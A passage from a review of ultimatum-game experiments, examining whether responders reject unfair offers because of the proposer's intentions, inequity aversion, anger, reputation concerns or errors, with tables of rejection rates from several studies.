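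The answers were fairly consistent from game to game. Of the 235 people who rejected 8–2 when the alternative was 7–3, 203 also rejected it when the alternative was 4–3. If the answers in the two games had been unrelated, about 127 would have rejected both. A quarter of the sample, 107 people, rejected 8–2 both when the proposer had no alternative and when his only alternative was worse for them. These people are the most likely to be averse to inequity, although a habit of refusing small shares would produce the same answers.

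### How people judge whether an offer is unkind

Showing that intentions matter is easier than explaining how people judge them. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory, an offer's kindness is the amount offered minus the midpoint of what the proposer could have given. An offer of 2 has a kindness of −2.5 if the proposer could have chosen 3–7 (3 for himself, 7 for the responder), and −1.5 if he could have chosen 5–5. The theory therefore predicts more rejections in the 3–7 game, but Hinz and Nicklisch found fewer, 48 per cent compared with 57 per cent in the 5–5 game. Responders seem to make some allowance for a proposer who could have been generous only by taking less than the responder. When the alternative is 9–1, 8–2 counts as slightly kind under the theory, which predicts that nobody will reject it, but almost a third of responders did.

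Falk and Fischbacher's theory does better in these games. It treats an unequal offer as fully intentional if the proposer could have given the responder more and still received at least as much as she did. Alternatives of 7–3, 5–5 and 4–3 all meet this condition, and their rejection rates are within three percentage points of one another. When the alternative would have left the proposer with less than the responder, the theory treats the unequal offer as only partly intentional, and responders did reject it less often. But the theory treats the offer as much less intentional when the alternative was 3–7, which would have left him with 4 less than her, than when it was 3–4, which would have left him with only 1 less. Responders rejected about equally often in both cases.

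The theory runs into more trouble when the proposer has four options. Hinz and Nicklisch ran five such games, each of which included 8–2 and either 5–5 or 6–4. In all five, the proposer could have given more and still not fallen behind, so Falk and Fischbacher's theory predicts a single rejection rate. There were two clusters instead:

| The proposer's alternatives to 8–2 | Responders who rejected 8–2 |
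|---|---|
| 10–0, 9–1, 6–4 | 48% |
| 10–0, 9–1, 5–5 | 50% |
| 9–1, 7–3, 6–4 | 59% |
| 9–1, 7–3, 5–5 | 61% |
| 7–3, 6–4, 5–5 | 62% |

In the two games with the lower rates, 8–2 was the second-best of the four splits for the responder. In the other three, at least two of the alternatives were better for her. People apparently judge an offer by where it ranks among everything the proposer could have done, not just by whether he passed up a fair option. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory uses only the two ends of that range. It gives 8–2 the same kindness in the second and third rows of the table, where the rejection rates differ by nine points.

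Hinz and Nicklisch suggest keeping Falk and Fischbacher's approach but comparing the offer with the middle of the proposer's options. This accounts for the two clusters, but they chose the rule after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested on new games.

### When nobody chose the split

A stricter test than removing the proposer's alternatives is to take the decision away from the proposer altogether. *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared responders who believed that the split came from a proposer who would keep the rest, a third party with nothing to gain, or a random device. The smallest share responders would accept was lowest when a random device set the split, higher when the third party did, and highest when the self-interested proposer did.

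Retaliation alone doesn't easily explain the third-party result. Rejecting a third party's split takes money from the other player, who didn't choose it, and doesn't hurt the third party, who did. A responder therefore has no reason to reject if she only wants to punish whoever treated her badly, but she does have one if she can't stand being so far behind the other player.

In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) point out some weaknesses in Blount's comparison. Responders who faced human proposers had to decide both what they would offer and what they would accept before they learned which role they had, while those who faced a random device decided only what they would accept. Considering the proposer's position may have changed which offers the first group would accept. In one condition, Blount also told participants that proposers had made the offers when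 the experimenters had, and some participants may have noticed.

Blount avoided one problem by giving chance and human proposers the same distribution of offers. If a random device gives bad splits more often than people do, responders may get angry at the device for being unfair.

Falk and colleagues tested whether intentions matter with a game in which one player can treat the other kindly or unkindly. Two players start with 12 points each. Player A can take up to 6 points from player B or give up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then pass points back, or give up points to destroy three times as many of A's. In one condition, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter determined A's move by throwing two ten-sided dice in front of each B. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment. For example, there was a 7 per cent chance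 that A would take the full 6 points and a 24 per cent chance that A would give 6.

No B behaved fully selfishly when A chose, but 30 per cent did when the dice chose, keeping their points whatever had happened to them. On average, the others still punished losses and rewarded gains, but much more weakly than when A chose. The response in this game therefore depended mostly on intentions and partly on outcomes.

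The design could have exaggerated the difference, because the Bs stated in advance how they would respond to every possible move. People may be able to imagine being angry at a person who takes their money, yet feel angry at dice only after a roll has lost them money. If so, the experiment would have missed some of the reaction to bad luck.

Croson and Konow (2007), in *Double Standards*, looked for the same motives in a setting where no one had to give up money to punish. Either one player or chance first divided $10 between two people. In an unannounced second stage, either the first-stage recipient or an outsider on a fixed fee divided another $20 between the same two people. Self-interest, views about fair shares, and reciprocity each had a separate effect. Recipients punished players who had been stingy but did not reward generous ones, while outsiders did both and reacted more strongly.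 If ultimatum responders are like these recipients, the number of rejections understates how many people think an offer deserves punishment, because some who think so prefer to keep the money.

### Whom responders choose to hurt

In a two-player ultimatum game, rejecting an offer both punishes the proposer and makes the shares equal. Pfister and Böhm (2012), in *Responder Feelings in a Three-Player Three-Option Ultimatum Game*, tried to separate these effects by adding a bystander. The proposer divides the money among himself, the responder and the bystander. The responder can accept, or she can give up her own share to cancel either the proposer's share or the bystander's, while the other player keeps his.

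In the first study, 127 students each considered six imaginary divisions of €100. Across 762 choices, they accepted the division 351 times, wiped out the proposer's share 382 times, and wiped out the bystander's only 29 times. A second study used €20 of real money and gave each of 118 students a single offer, which the researchers had made up and presented as another person's choice. All 39 students who rejected the offer took the money from the proposer.

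The bystander had done nothing, so choosing to wipe out the proposer's share instead could show that responders care about intentions and not about inequality. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because someone who only wanted to reduce inequality could make the same choice. Suppose the proposer keeps €79, gives the responder €1 and gives the bystander €20. If the responder wipes out the proposer's share, she ends up €20 behind the bystander, but if she wipes out the bystander's, she ends up €79 behind the proposer. The proposer had a larger share than the bystander in five of the six imaginary divisions, and in the sixth they had €40 each.

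The real-money study included one offer that gave the bystander the most: €6 for the proposer, €5 for the responder and €9 for the bystander. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that the responder accepts this offer, however much she dislikes being behind, because rejecting it would cost her €5 and leave her further behind whichever player she spared.

Responders' reported emotions are more informative. In the second study, responders reported more envy when the bystander received more than they did, but those who felt more envy were no more likely to reject the offer. Ratings of unfairness and of anger at the proposer did predict rejection. So receiving less than someone else bothered people, but it didn't make them give up money unless they could hold someone responsible.

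Another three-player experiment, by Kagel and Wolfe, supports the same conclusion. As Falk and colleagues describe it, responders rejected low offers even when this created a new inequality with a third person who had no say. A responder who wanted equal shares should have been more reluctant to reject those offers.

### What responders do when punishment is free

Nicklisch and Wolff let the responder decide how much the proposer would be left with, which is a more direct way to learn what a rejection is meant to achieve.

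In one bargaining game, a proposer offers a responder part of €12. If she rejects the offer, she keeps a fixed fraction of it and decides how much of the remaining money he gets, from nothing to all of it. Suppose he offers €4 and she keeps half of any offer she rejects. Rejecting leaves her with €2, and she can give him anything from €0 to €10. If she dislikes unequal shares, she should give him €2, the same amount she keeps. If she wants to pay him back for being unkind, the usual theories of reciprocity predict that she will give him nothing, because each euro she withholds adds to her satisfaction and costs her nothing.

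The experiment had 153 responders, who answered for every possible offer in random order. One group kept half of a rejected offer, and the other kept a quarter.

| How responders treated proposers whose offers they rejected | Kept half | Kept a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Gave them the same as themselves | 17% | 16% |
| Gave them nothing | 18% | 38% |
| Gave them no more than themselves, and sometimes less, but not always nothing | 47% | 27% |

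The remaining responders accepted nearly everything, left proposers better off than themselves, or followed no clear pattern.

Only about one responder in six consistently made the shares equal. For at least some offers, about two thirds of responders in each group reduced the proposer's payoff below their own, which inequity aversion can't explain. This is the strongest evidence that most people who reject low offers want the proposer to lose out, not just to equalize the shares.

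But the usual theories of reciprocity don't describe these people well either. Many of them left the proposer more when he had offered more. Nicklisch and Wolff found this pattern in 41 per cent of responders who kept half of a rejected offer and in 21 per cent of those who kept a quarter. Responders who had to give up more to reject an offer were more likely to leave the proposer with nothing, which none of the theories predicts. Nicklisch and Wolff suggest that people may feel more coerced when their second-best option is much worse than their best, but they did not test the idea.

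The standard ultimatum game doesn't reveal why a responder rejects an offer. Whether responders want to teach the proposer a mild lesson, ruin him or make the shares equal, their only option is to reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

### How much each motive explains

Responders reject an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have chosen 5–5 than when he had no choice, and the difference gives a rough estimate of how many rejections are due to his choice. In the 2003 experiment by Falk and colleagues, the rejection rate was 44.4 per cent when he could have chosen 5–5 and 18 per cent when he had no choice, so his choice accounts for about three fifths of the rejections. In the Hamburg experiment, the rates were 57 and 35 per cent, so his choice accounts for about two fifths.

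Some of the rejections that remain may be due to mistakes, habits or anger at bad luck rather than inequity aversion. The proposer's choice may also affect responders without making them want revenge. A responder who knows that 5–5 was possible may have hoped for it, and the frustration model predicts that she will be angrier when she gets 2. This evidence suggests that intentions matter in roughly half of the rejections of an offer like $2 out of $10. Inequity aversion probably explains fewer than the other half, since only one responder in six made the shares equal when it was easy to do so.

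Proposers in Nicklisch and Wolff's game always chose their offers freely, so that last comparison can't show what people want when they reject a split that nobody chose. An experiment could test this by using dice to set the offers in their game.

Suppose a responder is offered €2 of the €12. If she rejects, she keeps half of her offer and chooses how much the proposer gets. In one condition the proposer picks the offer, and in the other dice pick it, with odds that match what proposers usually do. A responder who dislikes inequality strongly enough would reject in both conditions and leave the proposer €1, the same as herself. If she cares only about intentions, she would punish a proposer who chose the offer but accept the same offer from the dice. If she is angry enough to punish someone who isn't responsible, she may leave the other player with nothing even when dice picked the offer.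 Someone who rejects by mistake would have no reason to leave the other player any particular amount. The experimenters would need to pay every participant and have each one answer a real offer, so that rejecting costs money and low offers from the dice have a fair chance of making people angry.

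## Is anger enough, or must the rejection hurt the proposer?

Many responders who can set an unfair proposer's payoff leave him with less than they keep themselves, as angry people might. But anger might override a responder's preferences, or it might be a wish to hurt the proposer. Showing that angry people reject low offers doesn't distinguish these explanations, so experimenters also need to know what angry people do when a rejection can't hurt anyone else.

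### Evidence that anger matters

Pillutla and Murnighan (1996), in *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite*, proposed that a low offer wounds the responder's pride, and that she sees it as unfair, gets angry and rejects it out of spite. In their large experiment, responders rejected offers most often when they could judge whether an offer was fair and could hold the proposer responsible for it. Anger explained the rejections better than perceived unfairness did.

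Srivastava, Espinoza and Fedorikhin (2009), in *Coupling and Decoupling of Unfairness and Anger in Ultimatum Bargaining*, point out that Pillutla and Murnighan's measurements were open to question. Pillutla and Murnighan inferred both anger and perceived unfairness from open-ended comments that responders gave before deciding, and putting their anger into words may have changed what responders did next. Srivastava and colleagues therefore had 141 students decide first and answer questions afterwards. Of those offered $2 out of $10, 57 per cent rejected it, compared with 19 per cent of those offered $4. Anger averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale among students offered $2 and 2.8 among those offered $4. Anger and perceived unfairness each helped to predict rejection. But asking afterwards has its own drawback, because people who have just turned down money may report feelings that fit the choice.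 Ormos and Timotity (2023) raise this kind of concern about both studies.

Srivastava and colleagues then ran two experiments that don't rely on the ratings in the same way, changing what responders believed had made them angry. In the first, students imagined a teaching assistant humiliating them over an essay and recalled a similar experience of their own. The experimenters warned some of them that this exercise could leave people angry for 15 to 20 minutes. All the students then played what they thought was an unrelated bargaining game. Of the students who weren't warned, 14 of 15 rejected an offer of $1 out of $10, compared with 16 of the 27 who were.

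The warning also asked students not to let these feelings influence them, so some may just have been following instructions. The second experiment dropped the instruction and the upsetting story. Students described ordinary events from their lives, and the experimenters told some of them that the task had made earlier participants angry. Rejections of the $1 offer fell from 16 of 20 to 10 of 20. Telling students that the task made people sad had no such effect, and 21 of 27 rejected the offer.

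In both experiments, students with an alternative explanation for their anger thought the offer was about as unfair as the others did. They reported slightly less anger at it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The alternative explanation seems to have made them less likely to act on their anger. This is good evidence that anger contributes to rejections, and also suggests that many responders can set their anger aside when they have a reason to distrust it.

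### What brain scans add

In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 responders as they considered ten offers supposedly from people and ten from a computer. The experimenters had fixed the offers in advance and made both sets identical. Responders rejected offers of $1 or $2 out of $10 more often when they believed a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that also responds to pain, hunger and disgust. Responders with more activity there tended to reject more of the unfair offers, with a correlation of about 0.4.

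The comparison with a computer can't show that anger caused the rejections. A calm responder who believes in retaliation would also treat people and computers differently, because rejecting a person's offer of $2 takes $8 from someone who has behaved badly, while rejecting a computer's offer takes nothing from anyone. The insula activity is also ambiguous, since it might accompany a concern for fairness instead of an emotional reaction.

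In *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game*, Takagishi, Takahashi and colleagues (2009) tried to resolve the ambiguity by scanning 15 Japanese students as they played the impunity game, where a rejection can't punish the proposer or make the shares more equal. They reasoned that any insula activity in this game would have to reflect emotion. The right anterior insula was more active when students rejected unfair offers than when they accepted them.

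However, this argument assumes that insula activity must reflect either emotion or the pursuit of fairness. *Rejecting unfairness* (Civai, 2013) reviews experiments in which part of the insula was active when people rejected unequal splits on behalf of someone else, and when a split favoured them. Civai suggests that the activity signals a departure from the equal split people expect. That would fit Sanfey's and Takagishi's results too, so the scans don't establish that responders reject because they are angry.

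### Writing to the proposer

A responder in the standard game can complain only by rejecting the offer. In *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior*, Xiao and Houser (2005) had 148 pairs of students divide $20. In 86 of the pairs, the responder could also write the proposer a message, which he received together with her decision. Since he had already made his offer and they would not play again, the message couldn't earn her anything.

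Among responders offered a fifth of the money or less, 12 of 20 rejected the offer when they couldn't write and 6 of 19 when they could. The groups are small, and the difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a fall in rejections but not a rise.

Low offers upset the responders who could write. Of the 19 who received one, 15 wrote something that independent readers classed as negative. One who accepted $4 told the proposer, "You are lucky I'm broke!" If anger had overridden every other consideration, she could not have insulted him and still taken the money.

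Xiao and Houser give several reasons why messages might reduce rejections. Writing may relieve the anger. A reproach may be a satisfying punishment in itself. Or the responder may fear that taking the offer makes her seem to accept an inferior position, and a message lets her deny it. Relief might not require a reader, but the other two reasons depend on the proposer learning what the responder thinks. The experiment can't separate them, because the proposers received all the messages.

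### When the proposer keeps his share

Rejection rates in the impunity game are a more direct test than scans or messages. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30 to 40 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ultimatum game. The rate was similar in the private impunity game, where the proposer never learns of the rejection. They concluded that emotions such as anger and moral disgust lead people to disregard the immediate consequences. Following Frank's theory of commitment, they argued that these emotions keep a person's behaviour consistent, and that the person becomes known for it over time.

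Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, doubted that these rejections were private. In two of the Japanese experiments, responders handed their sealed decisions to an experimenter who later returned the same envelopes, so the responders may have felt that the experimenter knew their choices.

Ma and colleagues designed a stricter procedure for 427 students in Hefei, China. Each student picked an envelope containing the rules, an offer from an invented proposer and the money. The student carried it into a cubicle, took the money or left it inside, sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. In some sessions an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. Some envelopes said the proposer would learn of the decision, and others said he wouldn't.

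When nobody could know their choice, 26 of 83 students (31 per cent) turned down an offer of 2 yuan out of 10. When the proposer, the experimenter or both would know, between 53 and 59 per cent did, so being observed made a large difference.

Ma and colleagues attribute these private rejections to negative emotions, although they didn't ask the students how they felt. Their questionnaire gives some reason to doubt this explanation. In it, every student marked which of nine possible splits they would reject, with no money at stake. In the fully private condition, 36 per cent said they would reject 2 yuan out of 10, but 26 per cent said they would reject 9 yuan and 8 per cent said they would reject an equal split. Anger at a stingy proposer can't explain rejecting 9 yuan. Some students may have answered carelessly, and others may have disliked taking a large share from a stranger. The real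 decisions were not very costly either, since 2 yuan was worth about 30 US cents.

### Angrier, but more willing to accept

Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues (2023), in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, got a very different result. Their 156 students in Utrecht played with one another rather than with invented proposers. Each played 48 games, switching between the ultimatum game and the impunity game after every 12. The proposer could offer an equal split or a fifth of the total.

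Only the responders knew which of the two games they were playing, so a proposer who offered a fifth took the same risk and showed the same greed in both. Unfair offers were equally common in the two games, at a little over 40 per cent. Because proposers saw only their total earnings at the end of the session, a responder couldn't use a rejection in the impunity game to send a message or build a reputation. In practice, it was a private impunity game.

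Responders rejected 33.3 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5 per cent in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger at unfair offers in the impunity game, perhaps because they could do nothing about the unfairness. If the strength of their anger had determined whether they rejected an offer, they would have rejected unfair offers more often in the impunity game.

In each session, four responders also wore electrodes that recorded their brain activity and the muscles used to frown and smile. Unfair offers made them frown slightly more, but frowning didn't predict rejection. A separate test of how people divide money with others predicted rejection better. Responders it classed as prosocial rejected 46 per cent of unfair offers in the ultimatum game, while those it classed as individualistic rejected 27 per cent.

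The measurements of anger are weaker than the comparison of rejection rates. Buskens and colleagues asked about emotions only after all 48 games, and the average for unfair offers in the impunity game was just 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately", so the results may not show how people act when they are furious. Each responder received only about 20 unfair offers, which limited the brain analysis, and there were too few rejections in the impunity game to study what predicted them. However, individualistic responders who reported more anger did reject more. Buskens and colleagues suspect that some of them reported anger afterwards to account for a choice that went against their own preferences, but they can't confirm this from their data.

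### Why the experiments disagree

The published rejection rates for unfair offers are far apart:

| Experiment | Ultimatum game | Impunity game, proposer learns | Impunity game, proposer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamagishi and colleagues, Japan | 60–70% | 30–40% | Similar |
| Ma and colleagues, China, experimenter watching | Not played | 59% | 58% |
| Ma and colleagues, China, nobody watching | Not played | 53% | 31% |
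| Buskens and colleagues, Netherlands | 33.3% | Not played | 6.5% |

The wording of the instructions can't fully explain why some impunity game experiments found few rejections. Bolton and Zwick found hardly any in 1995, and Yamagishi and colleagues attributed this to instructions that did not use the words "accept" and "reject". But Buskens and colleagues used those words and also found few rejections.

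Another difference is that the Japanese and Chinese experimenters controlled the offers that responders saw. A responder who suspects that no proposer exists will think that a rejection hurts nobody in either game, which could make her behave more similarly in the two. This might help explain why rejections fell by only about half in Japan but by four fifths in Utrecht. It doesn't explain why nearly a third of Ma's students left money in an envelope, because a responder who doubts that the proposer is real has less reason to feel insulted and, if anything, should find it easier to take the money.

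Expectations may also have played a part. Proposers who know they can't be punished usually offer less, so responders in an ordinary impunity game may learn to expect little. Buskens and colleagues prevented this by keeping the proposers ignorant of the game. But their responders still received an unfair offer in two games out of five, and after dozens of rounds such offers can hardly have surprised them. In the frustration model, an offer provokes less anger when the responder expected it. Ma's students, by contrast, made only one real decision. Repetition can't fully explain the difference, though, because Takagishi's students considered five unfair offers among ten and still rejected about 45 per cent of the unfair ones.

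The switching between games in Utrecht seems at least as important. A responder who plays both games can see that rejection costs the proposer money in one but not in the other, which encourages her to treat rejection as a way to reduce the proposer's payoff. Someone who plays only the impunity game doesn't see this contrast. The two high sets of rejection rates also come from Japan and China, and the low one from the Netherlands. None of these teams ran the same procedure in both regions, so a cultural difference is possible but untested.

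The Utrecht experiment provides the best evidence of how much the power to hurt the proposer matters, because it had real proposers and the same rate of unfair offers in both games. Ma's experiment provides better evidence of how people respond to a single offer in complete privacy. In both Japan and the Netherlands, responders rejected much less often when the proposer would keep his share anyway. Rejections fell by roughly half in one country and four fifths in the other.

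### Rejection without much anger

People can also reject unfair offers without being angry. In the first of the experiments that Civai reviews, participants answered some offers for themselves and others on behalf of a third person. They rejected unfair offers equally often either way, but rejecting went with stronger emotional arousal than accepting, as measured by how well their skin conducted electricity, only when they answered for themselves. Civai argues that people treat the equal split as a default and reject departures from it unless they have a reason not to.

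This shows that anger isn't necessary for a rejection, but the participants who rejected offers for someone else gave up none of their own money, which may be why they were calm. The third-person results don't show whether equally calm people would pay to uphold an equal split.

Private rejections may also come from a calmer motive than anger. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, a paper on how the offers people expect affect the offers they reject, interprets rejections in the impunity game as a refusal to take part in an unfair interaction. A person could refuse for that reason without getting angry, much as someone might decline a gift from a company she disapproves of.

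Disappointment may predict rejections better than anger does. Buskens and colleagues discuss an experiment in which responders reported their emotions before deciding. Rejection was only mildly related to anger and more strongly related to quieter negative emotions such as disappointment. The offers were invented and always unfair, so the experiment can't show how the same people respond to a mix of good and bad offers. The result could still fit the frustration model, because disappointment may be a better measure of a responder's frustration than anger.

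Studies of temperament give only modest support to the idea that rejection is an outburst. Gröndal, Ask and Winblad (2024), in *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game*, had 143 adults in Sweden respond to 30 offers, with insults attached to the low ones. People who described themselves as prone to anger rejected more of the lowest offers, but the correlation was 0.24, so the trait accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation. Average anger barely rose during the game, despite the insults. Dunn, Makarova and colleagues (2010), in *I'm Worth More than That*, found that people with more positive and less negative dispositions rejected more unfair offers. They suggest that such people think they deserve better, which is hard to reconcile with the view that people reject because they can't control negative emotions.

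If passing anger were the main cause, making people wait should prevent many rejections. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel tested this in *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011). Responders who answered at once rejected most low offers, while those who first waited about ten minutes accepted most of them. In *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz gave responders 24 hours to cool off. Rejections fell when the players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing ordinary sums of cash. A delay also gives people time to think about the money, so even a large fall in rejections doesn't show that fading anger was the only cause.

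### How anger and preference fit together

Buskens and colleagues present their result as evidence that preferences explain rejections better than emotions do. That conclusion depends on defining an emotional explanation as anger that overrides what a person wants. The frustration model, in which anger is a wish to hurt, also predicts that angry responders will take the money when the proposer keeps his share regardless, as most did in Utrecht. The experiment is strong evidence against overriding anger as the usual cause of rejections, but not against anger as a wish to hurt.

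The experiments by Srivastava and colleagues are hard to explain without anger. Students rejected offers less often when they could blame their anger on something else, even though they still thought the offers unfair. If they had rejected offers only out of a settled belief that unfair proposers deserve punishment, it should not have mattered whether an earlier task was supposed to make people angry.

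For most responders, then, anger is probably how the wish to retaliate feels, and it may also determine how strong that wish is when they choose. This makes it part of negative reciprocity rather than a competing explanation. Anger fits less well with inequity aversion. Buskens and colleagues note that their responders kept frowning after rejecting an offer, although the rejection should have satisfied anyone who only wanted equal shares. They treat this only as suggestive evidence, since they didn't design the experiment to separate the two preferences.

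Some people reject offers even when the rejection hurts only themselves. This happened with 6.5 per cent of the unfair offers in Utrecht and in 31 per cent of the private decisions in Hefei. Overriding anger may explain some of these rejections, but so may principle, habit or a mistake, and none of the experiments measured how many rejections had each cause.

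## Do rejections come from concern for reputation, or from mistakes?

People seem more willing to refuse a low offer when they are being watched, as Ma and colleagues found in Hefei. Responders may want the experimenter's good opinion, or they may want to be known for refusing low offers so that future proposers might offer them more. Researchers have tested these two possibilities separately.

### When the experimenter can't see

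In an experiment published in 1995, Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick compared the wish to punish with the wish to look good to the experimenter. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes the design. Each of three groups had ten proposers and ten responders, who played ten games with changing partners and were paid for all of them. In each game, the proposer divided $4 by choosing either an equal split or one that favoured him. The unequal split ranged from $2.20–$1.80 to $3.80–$0.20.

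One group played an ultimatum game in which the experimenter could see each person's choices. A second played the same game with the choices hidden from the experimenter, and a third played an impunity game with the choices visible. Backward induction predicts that the proposer will choose the unequal split and the responder will accept it. The table shows how often this happened in the last five rounds.

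| Game | Could the experimenter see the choices? | Unequal split offered and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum | Yes | 30% |
| Ultimatum | No | 46% |
| Impunity | Yes | 100% |

Hiding the choices made a difference of 16 percentage points, or 8 games out of 50, while taking away the power to punish made a difference of 70 points. The two ultimatum figures aren't acceptance rates, because both equal offers and rejections lower them. But the impunity figure means that responders rejected none of 50 unequal offers, including ten offers of 20 cents, even though the experimenter was watching. The students in Hefei behaved very differently when watched, so an experimenter's presence may matter in some settings, but it can't be the main reason people reject offers in the ultimatum game.

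### When later proposers can see

Fehr and Fischbacher, in *The nature of human altruism* (2003), tested whether responders care about their reputation with proposers. Responders played ten ultimatum games over 10 units of money, each with a new proposer, and stated the smallest amount they would accept. Proposers saw the responder's answers from earlier games in one condition and knew nothing about her past in the other.

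The average minimum acceptable offer was about 3 units without a visible record and more than 4 with one. It changed as soon as responders switched conditions, whichever they played first. Of the 94 responders, 82 per cent set a higher minimum when they could build a reputation, and the rest kept theirs roughly constant.

Most people, then, will refuse offers for the sake of later ones. But a responder who cared only about reputation would have accepted almost any offer when proposers couldn't see her record, and the average responder still wanted about 3 units out of 10. The average responder would refuse 2 units whether or not proposers could see her record. Concern for reputation would change her answer only for offers between about 3 and 4 units.

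This may explain an apparently conflicting result. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, Güney and Newell (2013) let responders in mini-ultimatum games meet the same partner again and build a reputation. Being able to build a reputation affected rejections of an 8–2 split only when they had removed the proposer's intentions from the offer. However, they recorded only whether people accepted 2, so they would have missed someone raising her minimum from 3 to 4, because she rejects 2 either way.

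Responders can also build a reputation as a group. Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) found many rejections even when proposers never learned how responders had answered, and more when proposers did learn. They suspect that the extra rejections were meant to teach proposers that responders in general are tough. Such lessons work to some extent. In another experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, proposers who had just had an offer rejected raised their next offer, which went to a different responder, by 7 per cent of the sum. On those figures, someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to get a stranger offered about 70 cents more. A responder who cared only about her own money would not do this.

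### Habits from repeated life

People may also reject offers in anonymous games out of habit. Güney and Newell cite Burnham and Johnson, who argued in 2005 that participants confuse the laboratory with everyday life, where they often meet the same people again. They also cite an experiment by Haley and Fessler, in which people gave away more money when the computer screen displayed a pair of eyes. This suggests that a hint of being watched can affect generosity, but it doesn't show that it affects rejections.

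Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, reject this explanation. They point out that responders raised their minimums as soon as a reputation became possible, so they must have been able to tell the two situations apart. Participants also seem to believe what experimenters tell them. When Fehr and Henrich questioned 120 players after a series of anonymous group games, 96 per cent said they had assumed that they would meet new people each round and that nobody would learn who they were.

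Fehr and Henrich's other main evidence is an experiment by Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr in which several responders received the same offer. The proposer lost his money only if all of them refused. A lone responder rejected an offer of 20 per cent with probability 0.8, while each of five responders rejected it with probability 0.15. Responders who expected all the others to refuse rejected as often as a lone responder did. The two games are equally foreign to daily life, so a fixed habit of refusing small shares should have produced similar rejection rates in both.

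These results rule out a habit that people apply blindly, but people might still start from a habit and adjust it only partly. Someone who normally refuses anything below 4 might lower her minimum to 3 when she is anonymous, without going all the way to zero. Fehr and Henrich discuss a related idea, that people unconsciously expect to be identified, and object that its supporters never state it precisely enough to test. Partial adjustment can be tested, because it implies that people's minimums should keep falling as they get used to anonymous games. However, ten rounds give people little experience of such games compared with a lifetime of dealing with others who remember what they did.

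### Could selfish people be making mistakes?

Testing the error explanation requires a precise model of mistakes. The usual one is the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model usually make the best reply to each other but sometimes make mistakes, and the more a mistake would reduce their payoff, the less often they make it.

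Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, a paper they revised in 2022, asked whether selfish people who choose in this way would behave like real responders. Call the whole sum 1 and the offer *x*. A selfish responder gets *x* by accepting and 0 by rejecting, and in the standard version of the theory the probability that she accepts is

e^(λ*x*) / (e^(λ*x*) + 1)

The number λ measures how reliably she picks the better option. If λ is 0, she might as well toss a coin, and as λ grows she comes closer to never making a mistake. For a sum of $10, the formula gives these rejection rates:

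| Offer | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | λ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $1 | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| $2 | 31% | 17% | 4% |
| $5 | 12% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

In the model, as in experiments, rejections become rarer as offers rise. But whatever the value of λ, a selfish responder never rejects a positive offer more than half the time, because she can't be more likely to make a mistake than to choose correctly. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eleven studies in which people responded to actual offers, leaving out the highest stakes. Unlike the model's selfish responder, people rejected a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them. They also accepted offers of zero significantly less than half the time.

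The formula also fails to explain why generous offers are profitable. If responders followed it, the proposer's most profitable offer would never exceed about 22 per cent of the sum, which is well below the most profitable offers with real responders.

Akdeniz and van Veelen's second test concerns responders who state a minimal acceptable offer in advance. A selfish responder who raises her minimum from $2 to $3 gains nothing and may lose an offer she would have been better off accepting. Raising it further lowers her expected earnings more, which makes the mistake more serious. The theory therefore predicts that zero will be the most common minimum and that higher minimums will be steadily rarer.

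In pooled data from eight studies, more people set a minimum acceptable offer above 25 per cent and up to 50 per cent than below 25 per cent. Random mistakes by selfish people can't produce that pattern. Some responders may still have made mistakes. In the three studies that asked about every offer separately, Akdeniz and van Veelen excluded people whose answers switched back and forth without a recognisable pattern, which may have removed some of the most careless participants.

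Quantal response also covers only random mistakes. If many responders shared the same misunderstanding, such as thinking that a refusal would bring a better offer, they might well set minimums of 30 or 40 per cent. The other experiments are evidence against this. People who thought they were haggling should also have refused low offers in Bolton and Zwick's impunity game, but after five rounds of practice none did. Fehr and Fischbacher's responders understood the rules well enough to change their minimums as soon as a reputation became worth having.

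### How a costly disposition can spread

If rejecting an offer always costs money, it is puzzling that people evolved, or learned from one another, to do it. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), proposed that chance alone could explain this. They simulated 100 players, each with a fixed offer and a fixed minimum they would accept. Players tended to copy higher earners, but imperfectly, and occasionally adopted a random new strategy. Under a range of conditions, average offers settled between 30 and 50 per cent of the sum, and average minimums between 25 and 40 per cent.

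Akdeniz and van Veelen think that these averages come mainly from the way new strategies entered the simulation. Each new minimum was equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the whole sum, so new minimums averaged half the sum. Players with lower minimums earned more, which kept existing minimums below that level, so new ones usually raised the average. When they instead limited each change in a minimum to a tenth of the sum, the averages dropped considerably.

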